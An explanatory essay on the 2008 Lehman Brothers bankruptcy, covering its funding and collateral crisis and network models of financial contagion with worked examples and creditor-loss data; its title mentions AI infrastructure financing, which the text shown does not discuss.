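# How the 2008 failure of Lehman Brothers spread through the financial system, and what it shows about the financing of AI infrastructure

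## What Lehman Brothers was and how it ran out of cash

Lehman Brothers was the fourth-largest investment bank in the United States when its parent company, Lehman Brothers Holdings, filed for bankruptcy in the early hours of Monday 15 September 2008. The filing remains the largest in American history. Lehman traded bonds and shares, arranged the sale of new securities, made mortgages and bundled them into bonds, managed money for clients, and dealt in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. It was also a prime broker, which meant it held hedge funds' assets, lent to the funds and settled their trades.

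Much of the detailed evidence about Lehman's last months comes from an investigation by Anton Valukas, a Chicago lawyer. The bankruptcy court appointed him to find out why Lehman had failed and whether anyone owed its creditors compensation. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) draws on internal emails, board minutes and interviews with most of the people involved. Joe Pimbley, a consultant who worked on the investigation, later wrote a much shorter account of the same events.

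### A balance sheet with little room for loss

At the end of May 2008, Lehman had $639 billion of assets and $26 billion of equity, according to Pimbley's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*. Equity is what remains for shareholders after subtracting a firm's debts from its assets, and a firm is solvent if its equity is positive. Lehman's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its equity, was about 24.6, which was ordinary for a securities firm at the time.

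Suppose a firm owns $100 of assets and owes $96. If the assets lose 4% of their value, they are worth only as much as the debt, and the shareholders have nothing left. If the firm owed only $50, the same fall would erase 8% of its equity, and the firm would carry on. In general, the percentage fall in assets that wipes out a firm's equity is its equity divided by its assets. For Lehman that was $26 billion divided by $639 billion, or about 4.1%, so each 1% fall in the value of its assets erased about a quarter of its equity.

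Lehman had less room for losses than its published accounts showed. At the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008, it used an accounting device, known inside the firm as Repo 105, to temporarily take about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet. Counting those assets raises its leverage to about 26.5 and lowers the loss that would have wiped out its equity to about 3.8% of assets.

A 4% fall would be unlikely for a firm that held mostly government bonds, but Lehman had moved into assets that were hard to value and slow to sell. From 2006 its managers shifted from buying securities to resell, which the investigators called the "moving business", to keeping assets for the long term, the "storage business". They bought commercial property, private equity stakes and loans to companies that were already deep in debt. They sped up in early 2007 because more cautious rivals were pulling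 back and they saw a chance to gain ground. In May 2007 Lehman committed $11 billion to the purchase of Archstone, which owned apartment buildings. It could not find enough buyers to take over its share, and in October it had to fund the riskiest $6 billion itself.

### Debts that fell due every morning

A firm is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts. A solvent firm can still be illiquid, meaning that it doesn't have, and can't raise, enough cash to pay what is due today.

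Lehman got much of its cash from repos, which are short loans, often overnight, made against securities that the borrower agrees to buy back at a slightly higher price. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, counts more than $200 billion of repos among Lehman's liabilities in early 2008, and Lehman renewed them continuously. The lender protects itself by lending less than the securities are worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a 5% haircut, a borrower can raise $190 billion against $200 billion of securities. If lenders raise the haircut to 10%, the same securities bring in $180 billion, and the borrower has to find the missing $10 billion when the loans come up for renewal.

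Lehman also issued commercial paper, which is company debt that usually falls due within weeks or months. It is unsecured, so buyers had no collateral to sell if Lehman failed. Lehman's more stable funding was about $115 billion of unsecured debt that was not due for at least a year.

Lehman and its trading partners owed each other money on derivatives contracts. If Lehman owed a bank $10 million on one contract and the bank owed Lehman $7 million on another, netting left Lehman owing $3 million. One type of derivative, the credit default swap (CDS), pays out if a named borrower defaults. Traders bought and sold CDS on Lehman itself, and the price rose and fell with how likely they thought Lehman was to default.

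Lehman's ability to open for business on a given morning therefore depended on its cash-flow health, meaning how far its incoming cash and reserves covered its promised payments when they fell due. That depended on lenders' willingness to renew their loans. Pimbley observes that for a firm funded this way, lenders' beliefs about its solvency matter more than whether it is solvent.

### The clearing banks ask for more

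Money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let their investors withdraw on demand, often lent to Lehman overnight through a clearing bank. The clearing bank held the securities and moved the cash. JPMorgan Chase did this for most of Lehman's repos of this kind, which exposed it to risk for only part of each day. In the morning JPMorgan repaid the funds and took the securities as collateral for its own loan to Lehman. By evening Lehman had normally agreed new repos, and the incoming cash repaid JPMorgan. If the funds declined to lend again, JPMorgan had to either carry the loan overnight or put Lehman into default.

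Early in 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York urged clearing banks to protect themselves better against this risk. JPMorgan had been advancing cash against the full value of the securities. In February it told its dealer clients that it would phase in haircuts during the day as well. By August Lehman had posted $9.7 billion of collateral to meet the new requirement. Other banks also wanted protection. Citigroup took a $2 billion deposit in June, and HSBC had nearly $1 billion by early September.

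Some of the collateral Lehman gave JPMorgan offered poor protection. Lehman valued one batch of complex debt securities at close to their $3.5 billion face value, while a pricing service that JPMorgan hired valued them at $2 billion. JPMorgan later realised that $8 billion of the short-term debt it held as collateral was backed by Lehman's own credit. That backing would be nearly worthless if Lehman defaulted, which was when JPMorgan would need the collateral.

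Lehman meanwhile reassured investors by publishing the size of its "liquidity pool", the cash and easily sold assets it kept for emergencies. Valukas found that the pool included deposits and securities that Lehman had already given to its clearing banks. The rating agencies did not know this, and Lehman's executives did not tell the board until the evening of 14 September. Two days before the bankruptcy, the stated pool was $41 billion, but Lehman could readily turn only about $2 billion of it into cash.

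### The last week

On Tuesday 9 September a South Korean official announced that the state-run Korea Development Bank had ended talks about investing in Lehman. Lehman's shares lost nearly half their value that day and closed at $7.79. The yearly cost of insuring its debt with CDS jumped by almost two percentage points, or about $200,000 for every $10 million of debt. Some hedge funds took their business away, and short-term lenders cut their credit lines. JPMorgan called Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, to ask for another $5 billion of collateral, and Fuld agreed to send $3 billion at once. Overnight the two banks' lawyers negotiated new contracts that made the parent company liable to JPMorgan for all its subsidiaries' debts, whether or not they arose from clearing.

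Lehman announced its third-quarter results on Wednesday, eight days early, reporting a loss of $3.9 billion. Fuld presented a plan to move most of the commercial property into a separate company and sell a majority of the investment management arm, but analysts were unconvinced. Moody's, a credit rating agency, warned of a downgrade unless Lehman completed a deal with a partner by the following Monday. Also on Wednesday, Lehman's head of legal affairs called a bankruptcy law firm without asking anyone's permission.

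Lehman's shares opened on Thursday almost 40% below Wednesday's close. Lehman sent JPMorgan a further $600 million, bringing the total since Tuesday to $3.6 billion. JPMorgan then asked for $5 billion in cash by the next morning and warned in writing that it could otherwise stop extending credit. One Lehman executive recalled asking what would keep JPMorgan from demanding $10 billion the day after, and being told "maybe we will". Fuld told the board that the liquidity pool would shrink to $30 billion and that trading partners were refusing even high-grade collateral from Lehman.

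Lehman paid the $5 billion on Friday, bringing the total it had given JPMorgan in four days to $8.6 billion. Valukas records that by the close of business that day, Lehman counted less than $2 billion that it could easily turn into cash.

Pimbley names the clearing banks' demands as the immediate cause of Lehman's failure, while Ball gives more weight to the loss of repo lending. The amounts support Ball, because if lenders had declined to renew a twentieth of a $200 billion repo book, Lehman would have lost $10 billion in cash, more than JPMorgan took that week. The collateral calls probably affected when Lehman went bankrupt more than whether it did. Valukas found enough evidence for an arguable but weak legal claim that JPMorgan had demanded too much. The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010) pointed out that this was the one exception in a report that mostly cleared the banks.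 JPMorgan's own figures suggest that its demands were not excessive. After the bankruptcy, it said that Lehman owed it $7.60 billion, against which it held $7.14 billion in cash and money market funds.

Lehman's remaining hope was to find a buyer. On Friday evening the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, told the heads of twelve large financial firms at the New York Fed that "not one penny" would come from the government. Valukas found that this statement began as a bargaining position, and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission thought most of the bankers had taken it as one.

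Bank of America had already reviewed Lehman's books and identified $65 billion to $67 billion of assets that it would not take at any price. On Saturday the bank opened talks with Merrill Lynch instead, while Fuld kept calling Bank of America's chief executive and could not reach him.

The British bank Barclays was now the only potential buyer left. The assembled firms agreed to put up at least $20 billion to take on Lehman's worst assets, and for a few hours a sale looked likely. But the New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's obligations until the purchase closed. British rules required a shareholder vote before Barclays could give one, and the British regulator, the Financial Services Authority, would not waive the requirement. By Sunday afternoon in London, the deal had failed. New York Fed officials told Lehman's representatives that the company needed to file for bankruptcy.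 The board voted to do so that night, and the petition reached the court at 1:45 on Monday morning.

Administrators took over Lehman's London business, but its New York broker-dealer stayed open for several more days while Barclays arranged to buy much of it. The Fed kept the broker-dealer running with overnight loans, about $28 billion on the first night.

### Insolvent, or only out of cash?

Lehman did not have the cash to open on 15 September. It is less clear whether the firm was also insolvent, which bears on why the Fed let it fail. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, told Valukas he had concluded that Lehman was insolvent and lacked the collateral for a loan. Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, had advised him that they would be "lending into a run", and that the money would pay off some counterparties but the firm would still fail. Paulson said that Lehman had no hard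 assets to lend against, unlike the insurer AIG, which the Fed rescued a day later.

Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, spent years testing these explanations against the documents. He starts from Lehman's own figures for 31 August 2008 of about $600 billion in assets, $572 billion in liabilities and $28 billion in equity. Roughly $60 billion of the assets had doubtful valuations, and other financial institutions thought Lehman had overstated their value by $15 billion to $30 billion. Subtracting those amounts leaves equity between minus $2 billion and $13 billion. Ball adds that market prices were depressed in September 2008, and that Lehman was probably solvent if its loans are valued at what they would eventually repay.

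His case for a rescue does not depend on that, because the law of the time required a Fed loan to have satisfactory security but did not require the borrower to be solvent. Ball considers the worst possible run, in which Lehman must repay everything except its $115 billion of long-term debt. It would need $455 billion ($570 billion minus $115 billion), and repaying its secured lenders would free all $570 billion of its assets to serve as collateral. This calculation is weak in one respect, because it counts the assets at full value. An average haircut of a little over 20% would use up the whole surplus, and a lender might well ask for that much on property and private equity. Ball's more realistic estimate is more convincing. He puts Lehman's needs for some weeks or months at about $88 billion, a figure he concedes is speculative, and finds that it had at least $131 billion of assets of the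 kinds that the Fed's existing lending facility for securities dealers accepted.

*The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply to Ball on the economics blog Money and Banking, doubts that Lehman was solvent and that officials had the authority to lend to an insolvent firm. It also questions whether a loan would have limited the crisis.

The documents mostly support Ball on the narrower question of what officials believed at the time. He found no sign that officials had measured Lehman's collateral before the bankruptcy. When a commission set up by Congress later asked Bernanke for the size of the shortfall in dollars, he did not provide it. A draft plan by New York Fed staff from 10 September left room for Fed lending and raised no legal objection to it, although Geithner had not seen the draft.

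There may be no firm answer to whether Lehman was solvent. Ball's estimate ranges from insolvent to solvent because of a $15 billion disagreement about prices, which is less than 3% of Lehman's assets. The amount creditors eventually recovered cannot settle the question either, because the disorderly bankruptcy itself destroyed value. The manager of Lehman's estate estimated that the lack of preparation cost as much as $75 billion.

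### How distress reaches other firms

The spread of distress from one firm to others that would otherwise have stayed sound is called contagion, and it can travel in three ways:

- Direct loss: a firm that has lent to or traded with the failed company does not get its money back, and can lose up to the full amount of its counterparty exposure, meaning what it stands to lose if the other side fails to pay.
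- Withdrawal of funding: a lender that has lost money, or is afraid of losing it, stops renewing its loans to other borrowers.
- Doubt about similar firms: lenders pull back from companies that resemble the failed one, even where no debt connects them to it.

Common exposure can look much like contagion from outside. Many firms hold similar assets, so a single shock, such as a fall in house prices, hurts them all even though nothing has passed between them. Direct losses cannot explain everything that followed Lehman's failure, because the squeeze on funding hit many firms with no direct links to it (Metrick, 2019, *The Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy H*).

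Economists often call the first two of these "network effects". Here the term means only effects that pass from firm to firm through the debts between them, not the more familiar idea from the technology business that a product such as a telephone becomes more valuable as more people use it.

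## How one missed payment passes down a chain of debts

A creditor of a failed firm can lose money twice, first on its own loan and again if its other borrowers had also lent to the failed firm and can no longer pay. These losses are hard to calculate because the amount each firm can pay depends on what it receives from others, some of which may be waiting for it to pay them.

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, dealt with this by calculating every firm's payment at the same time. In their model a firm pays its creditors before its shareholders get anything, and it never pays out more than it has. If it can't pay everyone in full, its creditors share what there is in proportion to their claims. Each firm therefore pays the smaller of two amounts: what it owes, and what it has, counting whatever the other firms pay it. As a formula:

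pᵢ = min( Lᵢ , cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ )

Here pᵢ is the total firm i pays, Lᵢ is the total it owes, and cᵢ is the value of its assets outside the network, such as cash, securities and mortgages. The share of firm j's debts that it owes to firm i is aⱼᵢ, so if j owes 200 in all and 50 of that to i, then i receives a quarter of whatever j pays. The symbol Σⱼ means adding up these receipts from all the other firms.

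Eisenberg and Noe proved that at least one set of payments always satisfies the formula for every firm at once, and that under mild conditions there is only one. More than one set can work in unusual cases, such as when two firms owe each other 100 and own nothing else. The formula then holds whether both pay 100 or neither pays anything.

The payments can be calculated in rounds. The first round starts with every firm paying in full. If a firm could not cover its debts even then, its payments are reduced to what it has. Those cuts leave other firms with less, so the calculation repeats until a round changes nothing. Payments only fall from one round to the next and cannot go below zero, so they always converge.

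### Three firms in a chain

Suppose firm A owes B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes 80 to outsiders. Apart from these claims, A has assets of 110, B has 20 and C has 5. All three are solvent, with equity of 10 for A, 30 for B and 15 for C. Then A's assets fall in value from 110 to 60.

| Round | A pays B | B pays C | C pays outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
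| 3 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

In round 1 only A falls short, because of its own losses. In round 2 B has its own 20 plus the 60 it gets from A, so it can pay C only 80 of the 90 it owes. B fails only because A did. C then has 85 and pays the outsiders in full. Defaults come in waves, one per round, and several firms can fail in the same wave. The round in which a firm first falls short shows how many earlier waves it took to bring the firm down.

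A's assets lost 50, and shareholders of the three firms lost 50 in total: 10 at A, 30 at B and 10 at C. The debts determined who bore the loss but did not increase it. B's shareholders bore most of it, although nothing had gone wrong with B's own assets.

If B had held 40 instead of 20, it would have had 100 after A's default, enough to pay C in full and keep 10, and the defaults would have stopped with A. The calculation depends only on what A, B and C own, what they owe and to whom, so it works the same way whatever business they are in.

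### When default destroys value

Bankruptcy costs money because lawyers and administrators charge fees, customers leave, and assets sold in a hurry fetch less. *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network* (Rogers and Veraart, 2013) adds such costs to the Eisenberg–Noe model.

Suppose every default in the chain destroys half of the failed firm's assets. A has 60 and pays B 30. B then has 50, defaults, and pays C 25. That leaves C with 30, so C also defaults and pays the outsiders 15 of the 80 they are owed. The three bankruptcies have destroyed 70, which raises the total loss from the original 50 to 120. The outsiders bear 65 of this and shareholders bear 55.

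Default costs also mean that the same firms can end up in very different positions. Suppose two firms owe each other 100 and have 20 of other assets each. If both pay in full, each has 120, which is more than enough to cover its debt. But if both default and each default destroys half of the firm's assets, each firm receives 20, which gives it 40, loses half of that, and pays 20. Both outcomes are consistent with the same initial debts and assets. Without default costs, only the good outcome is possible. Rogers and Veraart found that, in general, many such outcomes can exist. The best one is found by assuming that every bank is solvent, then letting banks fail one after another until only solvent ones remain.

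They also asked when a group of banks would be able and willing to rescue a failing one. In the chain, A needs another 40 to pay B in full. B's and C's shareholders stand to lose 45 between them if A fails, so a rescue would be worthwhile, but B and C have only 25 of other assets to pay for it. Instead, before anyone defaulted, B could agree to accept 60 from A, and C could agree to accept 80 from B. The losses would then be the same as if bankruptcy cost nothing. Agreeing such a deal over a weekend with thousands of creditors would be much harder than with three firms and one debt between each pair.

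### Solvent, but waiting for money

Now suppose that A's assets are still worth 110 but A pays late. B is solvent, since it has 20 in cash and a good claim on A for 100, against the 90 it owes C. But the 90 is due today, and B can pay only 20. If B hands over all its cash, C then has 25 and owes 80. B and C both miss payments even though no asset in the chain has lost value.

B could solve the problem by borrowing 70 for a few days against its claim on A. But a lender that isn't sure why A is late may refuse, and if nobody lends to B, the missed payment passes down the chain. Ordinary companies run the same risk when they wait for customers to pay their bills.

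Amini, Cont and Minca (2011), in *Resilience to contagion in financial networks*, call this "cash-flow insolvency" to distinguish it from having debts greater than assets. They say derivatives dealers are prone to it. A dealer may promise to pay a client if some event happens and buy the same promise from another firm. On paper the two contracts cancel out. If the event happens and the other firm doesn't pay, the dealer still owes its client and may not have the cash. In the CDS market, such promises could pass through long chains of intermediaries.

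In Eisenberg and Noe's model, creditors receive their share of a failed firm's assets immediately, but real creditors can wait months or years while administrators sort out the estate. Amini and colleagues argue that, in the short run, it is most realistic to assume that creditors recover nothing. Prices soon after a default can also imply low recoveries. Detering, Meyer-Brandis and colleagues (2018), in *Managing Default Contagion in Inhomogeneous Financial Networks*, note that an auction three weeks after Lehman's failure valued its bonds at only 8.625% of face value. If creditors in the chain get nothing for now from a defaulting firm, B has 20, C has 5, and the outsiders receive none of the 80 they are owed.

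### Whether more links make the system safer

When a firm that borrowed from many lenders fails, each lender takes only a small loss, but the failure reaches more firms. Economists have disagreed about which effect matters more.

In 2000, Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale modelled four regions whose banks held claims on each other. One region unexpectedly needed more cash. *Propagation of Systemic Risk in Interbank Networks* (Hoffmann de Quadros, González-Avella and Iglesias, 2018) explains that contagion was smallest when every region was linked to all the others, because they shared the strain. Others reached the opposite view and modelled contagion between banks as an epidemic, in which each extra link is another route for infection.

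Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that either side can be right, depending on the size of the shock. In their model, banks owe each other money but must first pay outside creditors such as depositors. Each bank normally has some money left after paying these creditors. The critical shock equals this surplus multiplied by the number of banks, which is the total the system has to absorb losses.

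Suppose there are five banks with 10 to spare each, so the critical shock is 50. Each bank owes 100 to other banks and is owed 100 by them. In a ring, each bank borrows from only one other. In a complete network, each borrows equally from the other four. In a split network, the banks form a pair and a group of three, with no debts between the two groups. The table shows what happens when one bank loses 45 or 60. In the split network, that bank belongs to the pair.

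| Network | Loss of 45: banks in default | Loss of 45: outsiders lose | Loss of 60: banks in default | Loss of 60: outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Complete | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Split | 2 | 25 | 2 | 40 |

With a loss of 45, the first bank uses its spare 10 and falls 35 short. In the ring, the whole 35 falls on one lender, which uses its own spare 10 and passes on a shortfall of 25, and so on until the fifth bank absorbs what remains. In the complete network, four lenders lose 8.75 each, which each can cover from its own spare 10. A loss of 60 exceeds the banks' combined spare 50. In the complete network, the other four banks all have direct claims on the failing one, and all five default.

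The split network protects three banks from either loss, but only because outsiders bear more of the loss. With a loss of 60, the failed bank's depositors and other outside creditors lose 40 instead of 10. Acemoglu and colleagues rank networks by the number of defaults because in their model each default wastes a valuable long-term project. A government that has promised to protect depositors might rank the networks differently.

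The size of the debts between banks matters as well as their pattern. Suppose the five banks in the ring owed each other 15 instead of 100. The loss of 45 would then bring down two banks instead of four. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, for any pattern in which each bank's debts to the others equal its claims on them, scaling up all the debts between banks makes the system more fragile.

Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia's 2010 model instead uses a large network in which banks lend to one another at random. As Caccioli (2025) explains in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, a survey of network models, each bank spreads its loans evenly over its borrowers and recovers nothing from one that defaults. Gai and Kapadia call a bank vulnerable if the default of a single borrower would use up its equity. For example, a bank whose equity is a fifth of its loans to other banks is vulnerable if it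 has four borrowers and safe from any single default if it has six.

When banks have less than one link each on average, a failure stays local because it has few routes to spread. With somewhat more links, the vulnerable banks form a connected cluster, and one failure can bring down the whole cluster. With many links, few banks are vulnerable and large cascades are rare, but those that do happen reach almost every bank. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England described such a system as "robust-yet-fragile". Two networks in this state can look equally healthy, yet a failure can spread through one and not the other because of small differences in who lent to whom.

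Simulations with different rules produce different patterns. Hoffmann de Quadros and colleagues compare a simulation in which adding links first increased contagion and then reduced it with another in which adding links first reduced contagion and then increased it. Neither simulation can show whether a particular banking system has too many links without data on that system.

Real banking networks also differ from Gai and Kapadia's in that a few large banks have links to many others, while most small banks deal with only a few. Caccioli reports that simulated networks of this kind withstand the failure of a randomly chosen bank better, but are more fragile if one of the most connected banks fails. Amini and colleagues found that a bank adds most to instability if it has both many links and a large share of "contagious" ones, meaning links where its default alone would use up the lender's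 capital.

Regulators could forbid contagious links by requiring every bank to hold more capital than its largest loan to any other bank. Detering and colleagues showed that this isn't always enough, because in networks dominated by a few highly connected banks, several defaults at once can still bring down lenders that would have survived any one of them. A bank's capital has to rise with the number of borrowers it is likely to have, though less than proportionately.

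### A limit on direct losses

In these models, one default can cause many others. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) derives a limit on how likely this is, and the limit holds for any pattern of debts.

Suppose one firm has equity of w and outside assets of c. The most it can lose on those assets is c, and its own shareholders bear the first w. That leaves at most c − w for its creditors. Some of them are households or ordinary companies, so only a fraction β of the loss lands on other financial firms, where β is the share of the failed firm's debts that it owes to them. Those firms fail only once the losses have used up their equity. If W is the combined equity of a group of other firms, the failure cannot bring down the whole group when

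W > β(c − w)

In the chain of three firms, A has equity of 10 and assets of 110, and it owes all its debt to B, so β is 1 and the right-hand side is 100. B and C have combined equity of only 45, so the formula doesn't rule out their failure. A related formula gives the loss at A needed for both to fail as w + W/β, or 55. That matches the example, in which A lost 50 and C survived.

Glasserman and Young applied the limit to the 50 largest banks in the 2011 European stress tests. On average, these banks' outside assets were 24.9 times their equity, and they owed 14.9% of their debts to other financial firms. These figures imply that a typical bank's failure could not, through direct losses alone, bring down a group of banks whose combined equity was more than 3.2 times that of the failed bank.

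Lehman relied on money market funds, other banks and bond investors much more than on household deposits, so its β was probably far higher. If it had owed all its debts to other financial firms, the upper limit would have been more than 20 times its equity. This limit is loose in Lehman's case because many of its lenders held collateral.

Glasserman and Young also compared the probability that one bank's failure causes a given group of others to fail with the probability that all of them fail independently because of losses on their own assets. If all banks have the same amount of outside assets, contagion is never more likely than independent failure, for a wide range of assumptions about losses. In the European data, one of the five largest banks was less likely to cause two others in the top 50 to fail than the banks were to fail independently, unless the two were near the bottom of the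 list. Common exposure would weaken the case for contagion further, since it makes simultaneous failures more likely even without contagion. However, contagion can be more likely than independent failure if extreme losses are more common than these assumptions allow.

Part of the difference between these reassuring results and those of Acemoglu and colleagues comes from their assumptions about who gets paid first. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a failed bank repays depositors and other outsiders before it repays other banks, so the other banks absorb losses first. Glasserman and Young treat all creditors alike, so outsiders share the losses from the start. They argue that banks and ordinary investors often hold the same kinds of debt. That is a fair description of bonds, but it fits repos less well because repo lenders hold collateral and so in effect get paid first.

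Glasserman and Young found that bankruptcy costs must be quite large to add much to expected losses. The chain is an extreme case. Bankruptcy costs turned a loss of 50 into one of 120 there because A and B owe everything to the next firm in line and each default destroys half of what the firm has.

### Why simulations found few cascades

Well before Lehman failed, central banks had begun testing for contagion with data on the interbank market, in which banks lend to each other, mostly overnight and without collateral. A typical simulation starts with a record or an estimate of how much each bank has lent to every other. Researchers assume that one bank fails and that its lenders lose a fixed share of their loans to it. Any lender whose losses exceed its equity also fails, and the process continues until no more banks fail. The researchers then repeat the simulation with a different bank failing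 first.

*Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reviewed this work and found that contagious defaults were unlikely, although researchers could not rule them out in every country. If contagion did start, it could bring down a substantial part of the banking system. An earlier version of the survey, *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, reached the same conclusion in August 2007, a year before Lehman's bankruptcy.

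Researchers often lacked data on who had lent to whom and had to estimate the loans from each bank's totals. Spreading the loans too evenly in these estimates could make the system look safer against small shocks than it was, for the same reason that the complete network did well in the table above. *Contagion in the German interbank market* (Memmel and Stein, 2008) used data on the actual loans between all German banks and still found a very low overall risk of contagion. Contagion was possible if a large bank failed, and the outcome then depended heavily on which bank it was and how much its lenders lost.

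The low numbers make sense because most banks owe only a modest part of their debts to other banks, and most lenders have enough equity to absorb the loss of one borrower. The simulations also usually begin with a single failure in an otherwise healthy system, whereas in a real crisis many banks have already lost money on similar assets. Those earlier losses can decide whether a bank survives the next one, as a difference of only 20 in B's assets did in the chain.

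The simulations also assume that banks keep lending to each other until one defaults, and that they don't sell assets or hoard cash in the meantime. Glasserman and Young conclude that large losses from contagion need some channel other than direct losses between banks, such as forced sales, a general withdrawal of credit, or a loss of confidence in particular firms. The simulations are therefore good evidence that direct losses rarely cause a chain of failures, but much weaker evidence on whether a large firm can fail safely.

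### Losses before anyone defaults

In the Eisenberg–Noe model, a lender loses nothing as long as its borrower can still pay in full. In practice, a loan loses value when its borrower weakens, and a lender that values its loans at market prices has to record that drop as a loss. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by banking regulators that about two thirds of the losses from counterparty risk in the crisis came from such write-downs and a third from defaults.

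Several later models include this. The best known is DebtRank, which Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced. As Caccioli describes it, when a borrower loses some percentage of its equity, its lenders write down their loans to it by the same percentage. Suppose a bank's loan to another bank equals half of the lender's equity. If the borrower loses 20% of its equity, the lender loses 10% of its own. The lender's creditors then write down their loans to it by 10%, and so on. Losses grow as they pass from bank to bank if the banks' loans to each other are large enough compared with their equity.

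DebtRank can detect strain before any bank fails, but it can also exaggerate that strain. Suppose A's assets fall by only 3, from 110 to 107. A can still pay B in full. But A has lost 30% of its equity, so DebtRank writes down B's loan of 100 by 30. That uses up all of B's equity and makes a sound firm look insolvent. A later version of the model more plausibly lets lenders ignore a borrower's small losses and react more strongly as default comes closer.

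Other models add contagion through shared investments, in which one bank's forced sales lower the value of what other banks own. Together, studies of real banking systems suggest that this channel matters more than lending between banks. Caccioli and colleagues tested both channels on data for Austrian banks. Neither produced large cascades alone, but the combination could destabilise the whole system if the banks' other assets were similar enough. Losses on loans and falling asset prices each reduced the equity that banks had left to absorb the other. A study of Mexican banks also found that treating the two channels separately seriously underestimated total losses.

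## Who lost money on Lehman's debt

Creditors who wanted their money back from Lehman had to file claims with the bankruptcy court, and these records made it possible to check the simulations against a real failure. *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion* (Helwege and Zhang, 2014) uses them to compare what creditors claimed with what they could afford to lose.

### The creditors and their claims

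Creditors of the parent company filed 6,560 claims of more than $1 million each, totaling $534 billion. The true debt was much smaller. Some creditors claimed on each derivatives contract separately, without subtracting what they owed Lehman on other contracts. Others claimed on the parent's guarantees of subsidiaries that had not defaulted. Helwege and Zhang cite an estimate by the legal scholar Hal Scott that the claims were about four times too high.

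Trustees filed nearly two thirds of the claims by value. A trustee is a bank that represents the holders of a bond and usually has none of its own money at stake. The court records therefore don't show who owned most of Lehman's bonds. One study that Helwege and Zhang cite found that about 100 institutions hold a typical bond issue, so the losses were probably spread widely. The 5,882 claims not filed by trustees averaged $32 million, and half were below $5 million.

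For 163 creditors with publicly traded shares, Helwege and Zhang could compare the claim with the market value of the creditor's equity.

| | 110 financial firms | 53 other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average claim | $492 million | $65 million |
| Median claim | $34 million | $6 million |
| Largest claim | $15.8 billion | $920 million |
| Average claim as a share of equity | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| Median claim as a share of equity | 1.1% | 0.1% |
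| Largest claim as a share of equity | 75.7% | 83.6% |

None of these creditors would have lost all its equity even if Lehman had repaid nothing. The most exposed would have had little equity left to absorb other losses, but about 94% of the financial firms had claims worth less than 15% of their equity. No commercial bank's claim reached 1.5% of its assets.

Among nonfinancial companies, the energy company Dynegy had the largest claim, and the toy company 4Kids Entertainment had the largest claim relative to its assets, at 90%. On Lehman's advice, 4Kids had put its spare cash into auction-rate securities, which are long-term bonds whose interest rates reset at regular auctions. It had invested $31.5 million, and most of its claim was for triple damages. Among financial firms, the hedge fund manager GLG Partners had the largest claim relative to its assets. Lehman had founded GLG and still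 owned a quarter of it.

Direct losses on Lehman also explain little of the rescue that followed. In October 2008 the US government put $125 billion of capital into nine large financial institutions. Seven of them had derivatives claims on Lehman, but the claims totalled only $10 billion before the banks agreed to reduce them sharply. AIG, which the Fed had rescued in September, was not a Lehman creditor.

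### Minibonds in Hong Kong and Singapore

Some savers who lost money hadn't known they had any connection to Lehman. From 2002 Lehman arranged a series of notes under the brand name "minibonds", and local banks sold them to the public for a commission. The notes paid fixed interest for three, five or seven years, and many buyers treated them as a better-paying alternative to a bank deposit.

The issuer of a minibond used the savers' money to buy collateral, mainly synthetic collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities whose payments depend on credit default swaps on a pool of borrowers. The issuer also entered into swaps with Lehman, under which the savers in effect insured Lehman against default by any of several well-known companies. Lehman's payments on these swaps helped to fund the interest on the minibonds.

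Savers could therefore lose money if one of the named companies defaulted, if the CDOs lost value, or if Lehman stopped paying. Lehman's bankruptcy ended its payments and left the savers dependent on the CDOs, which few investors wanted to buy in late 2008.

Buyers in Hong Kong, where sales were largest, accused the banks of misleading them. The territory's legislature set up an inquiry, and by July 2009 the banks' payouts to minibond holders were set to exceed HK$6 billion. Part of the loss had thus moved to banks that had only sold the notes, and a list of Lehman's lenders would not have shown that liability.

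### What happens to creditors when a financial firm fails

Lehman was much larger than most financial firms that go bankrupt, so Helwege and Zhang also studied 142 bankruptcies of listed US financial firms between 1980 and 2010. Governments often rescue the largest firms before they go bankrupt. To include some of these, the researchers added 149 distressed firms, among them Citigroup, AIG and Bear Stearns. These were larger firms whose shares had been among the worst 5% of performers over three years. The researchers dated each firm's distress to the day its share price fell most and excluded cases where they found no news to explain the fall.

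Court papers listed the largest unsecured creditors, usually the top 20, in 88 of the bankruptcies. Among creditors with publicly traded shares, the average claim was about 0.25% of the creditor's equity, and the largest was 12.3%. Some creditors had lent to several failed firms, but adding up their claims raised the average to only 0.44%. Helwege and Zhang attribute the low figures partly to rules that cap a bank's lending to any one borrower at 15% of the bank's capital, and partly to the use of collateral.

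These figures cover only a small part of the debt. The 88 firms owed their listed unsecured creditors $256 billion, but the study left out the $227 billion of this owed through trustees. Helwege and Zhang argue that individual bondholders' stakes were too small to matter. That is plausible for most bondholders, but a few could have had dangerously large holdings even if the average was small.

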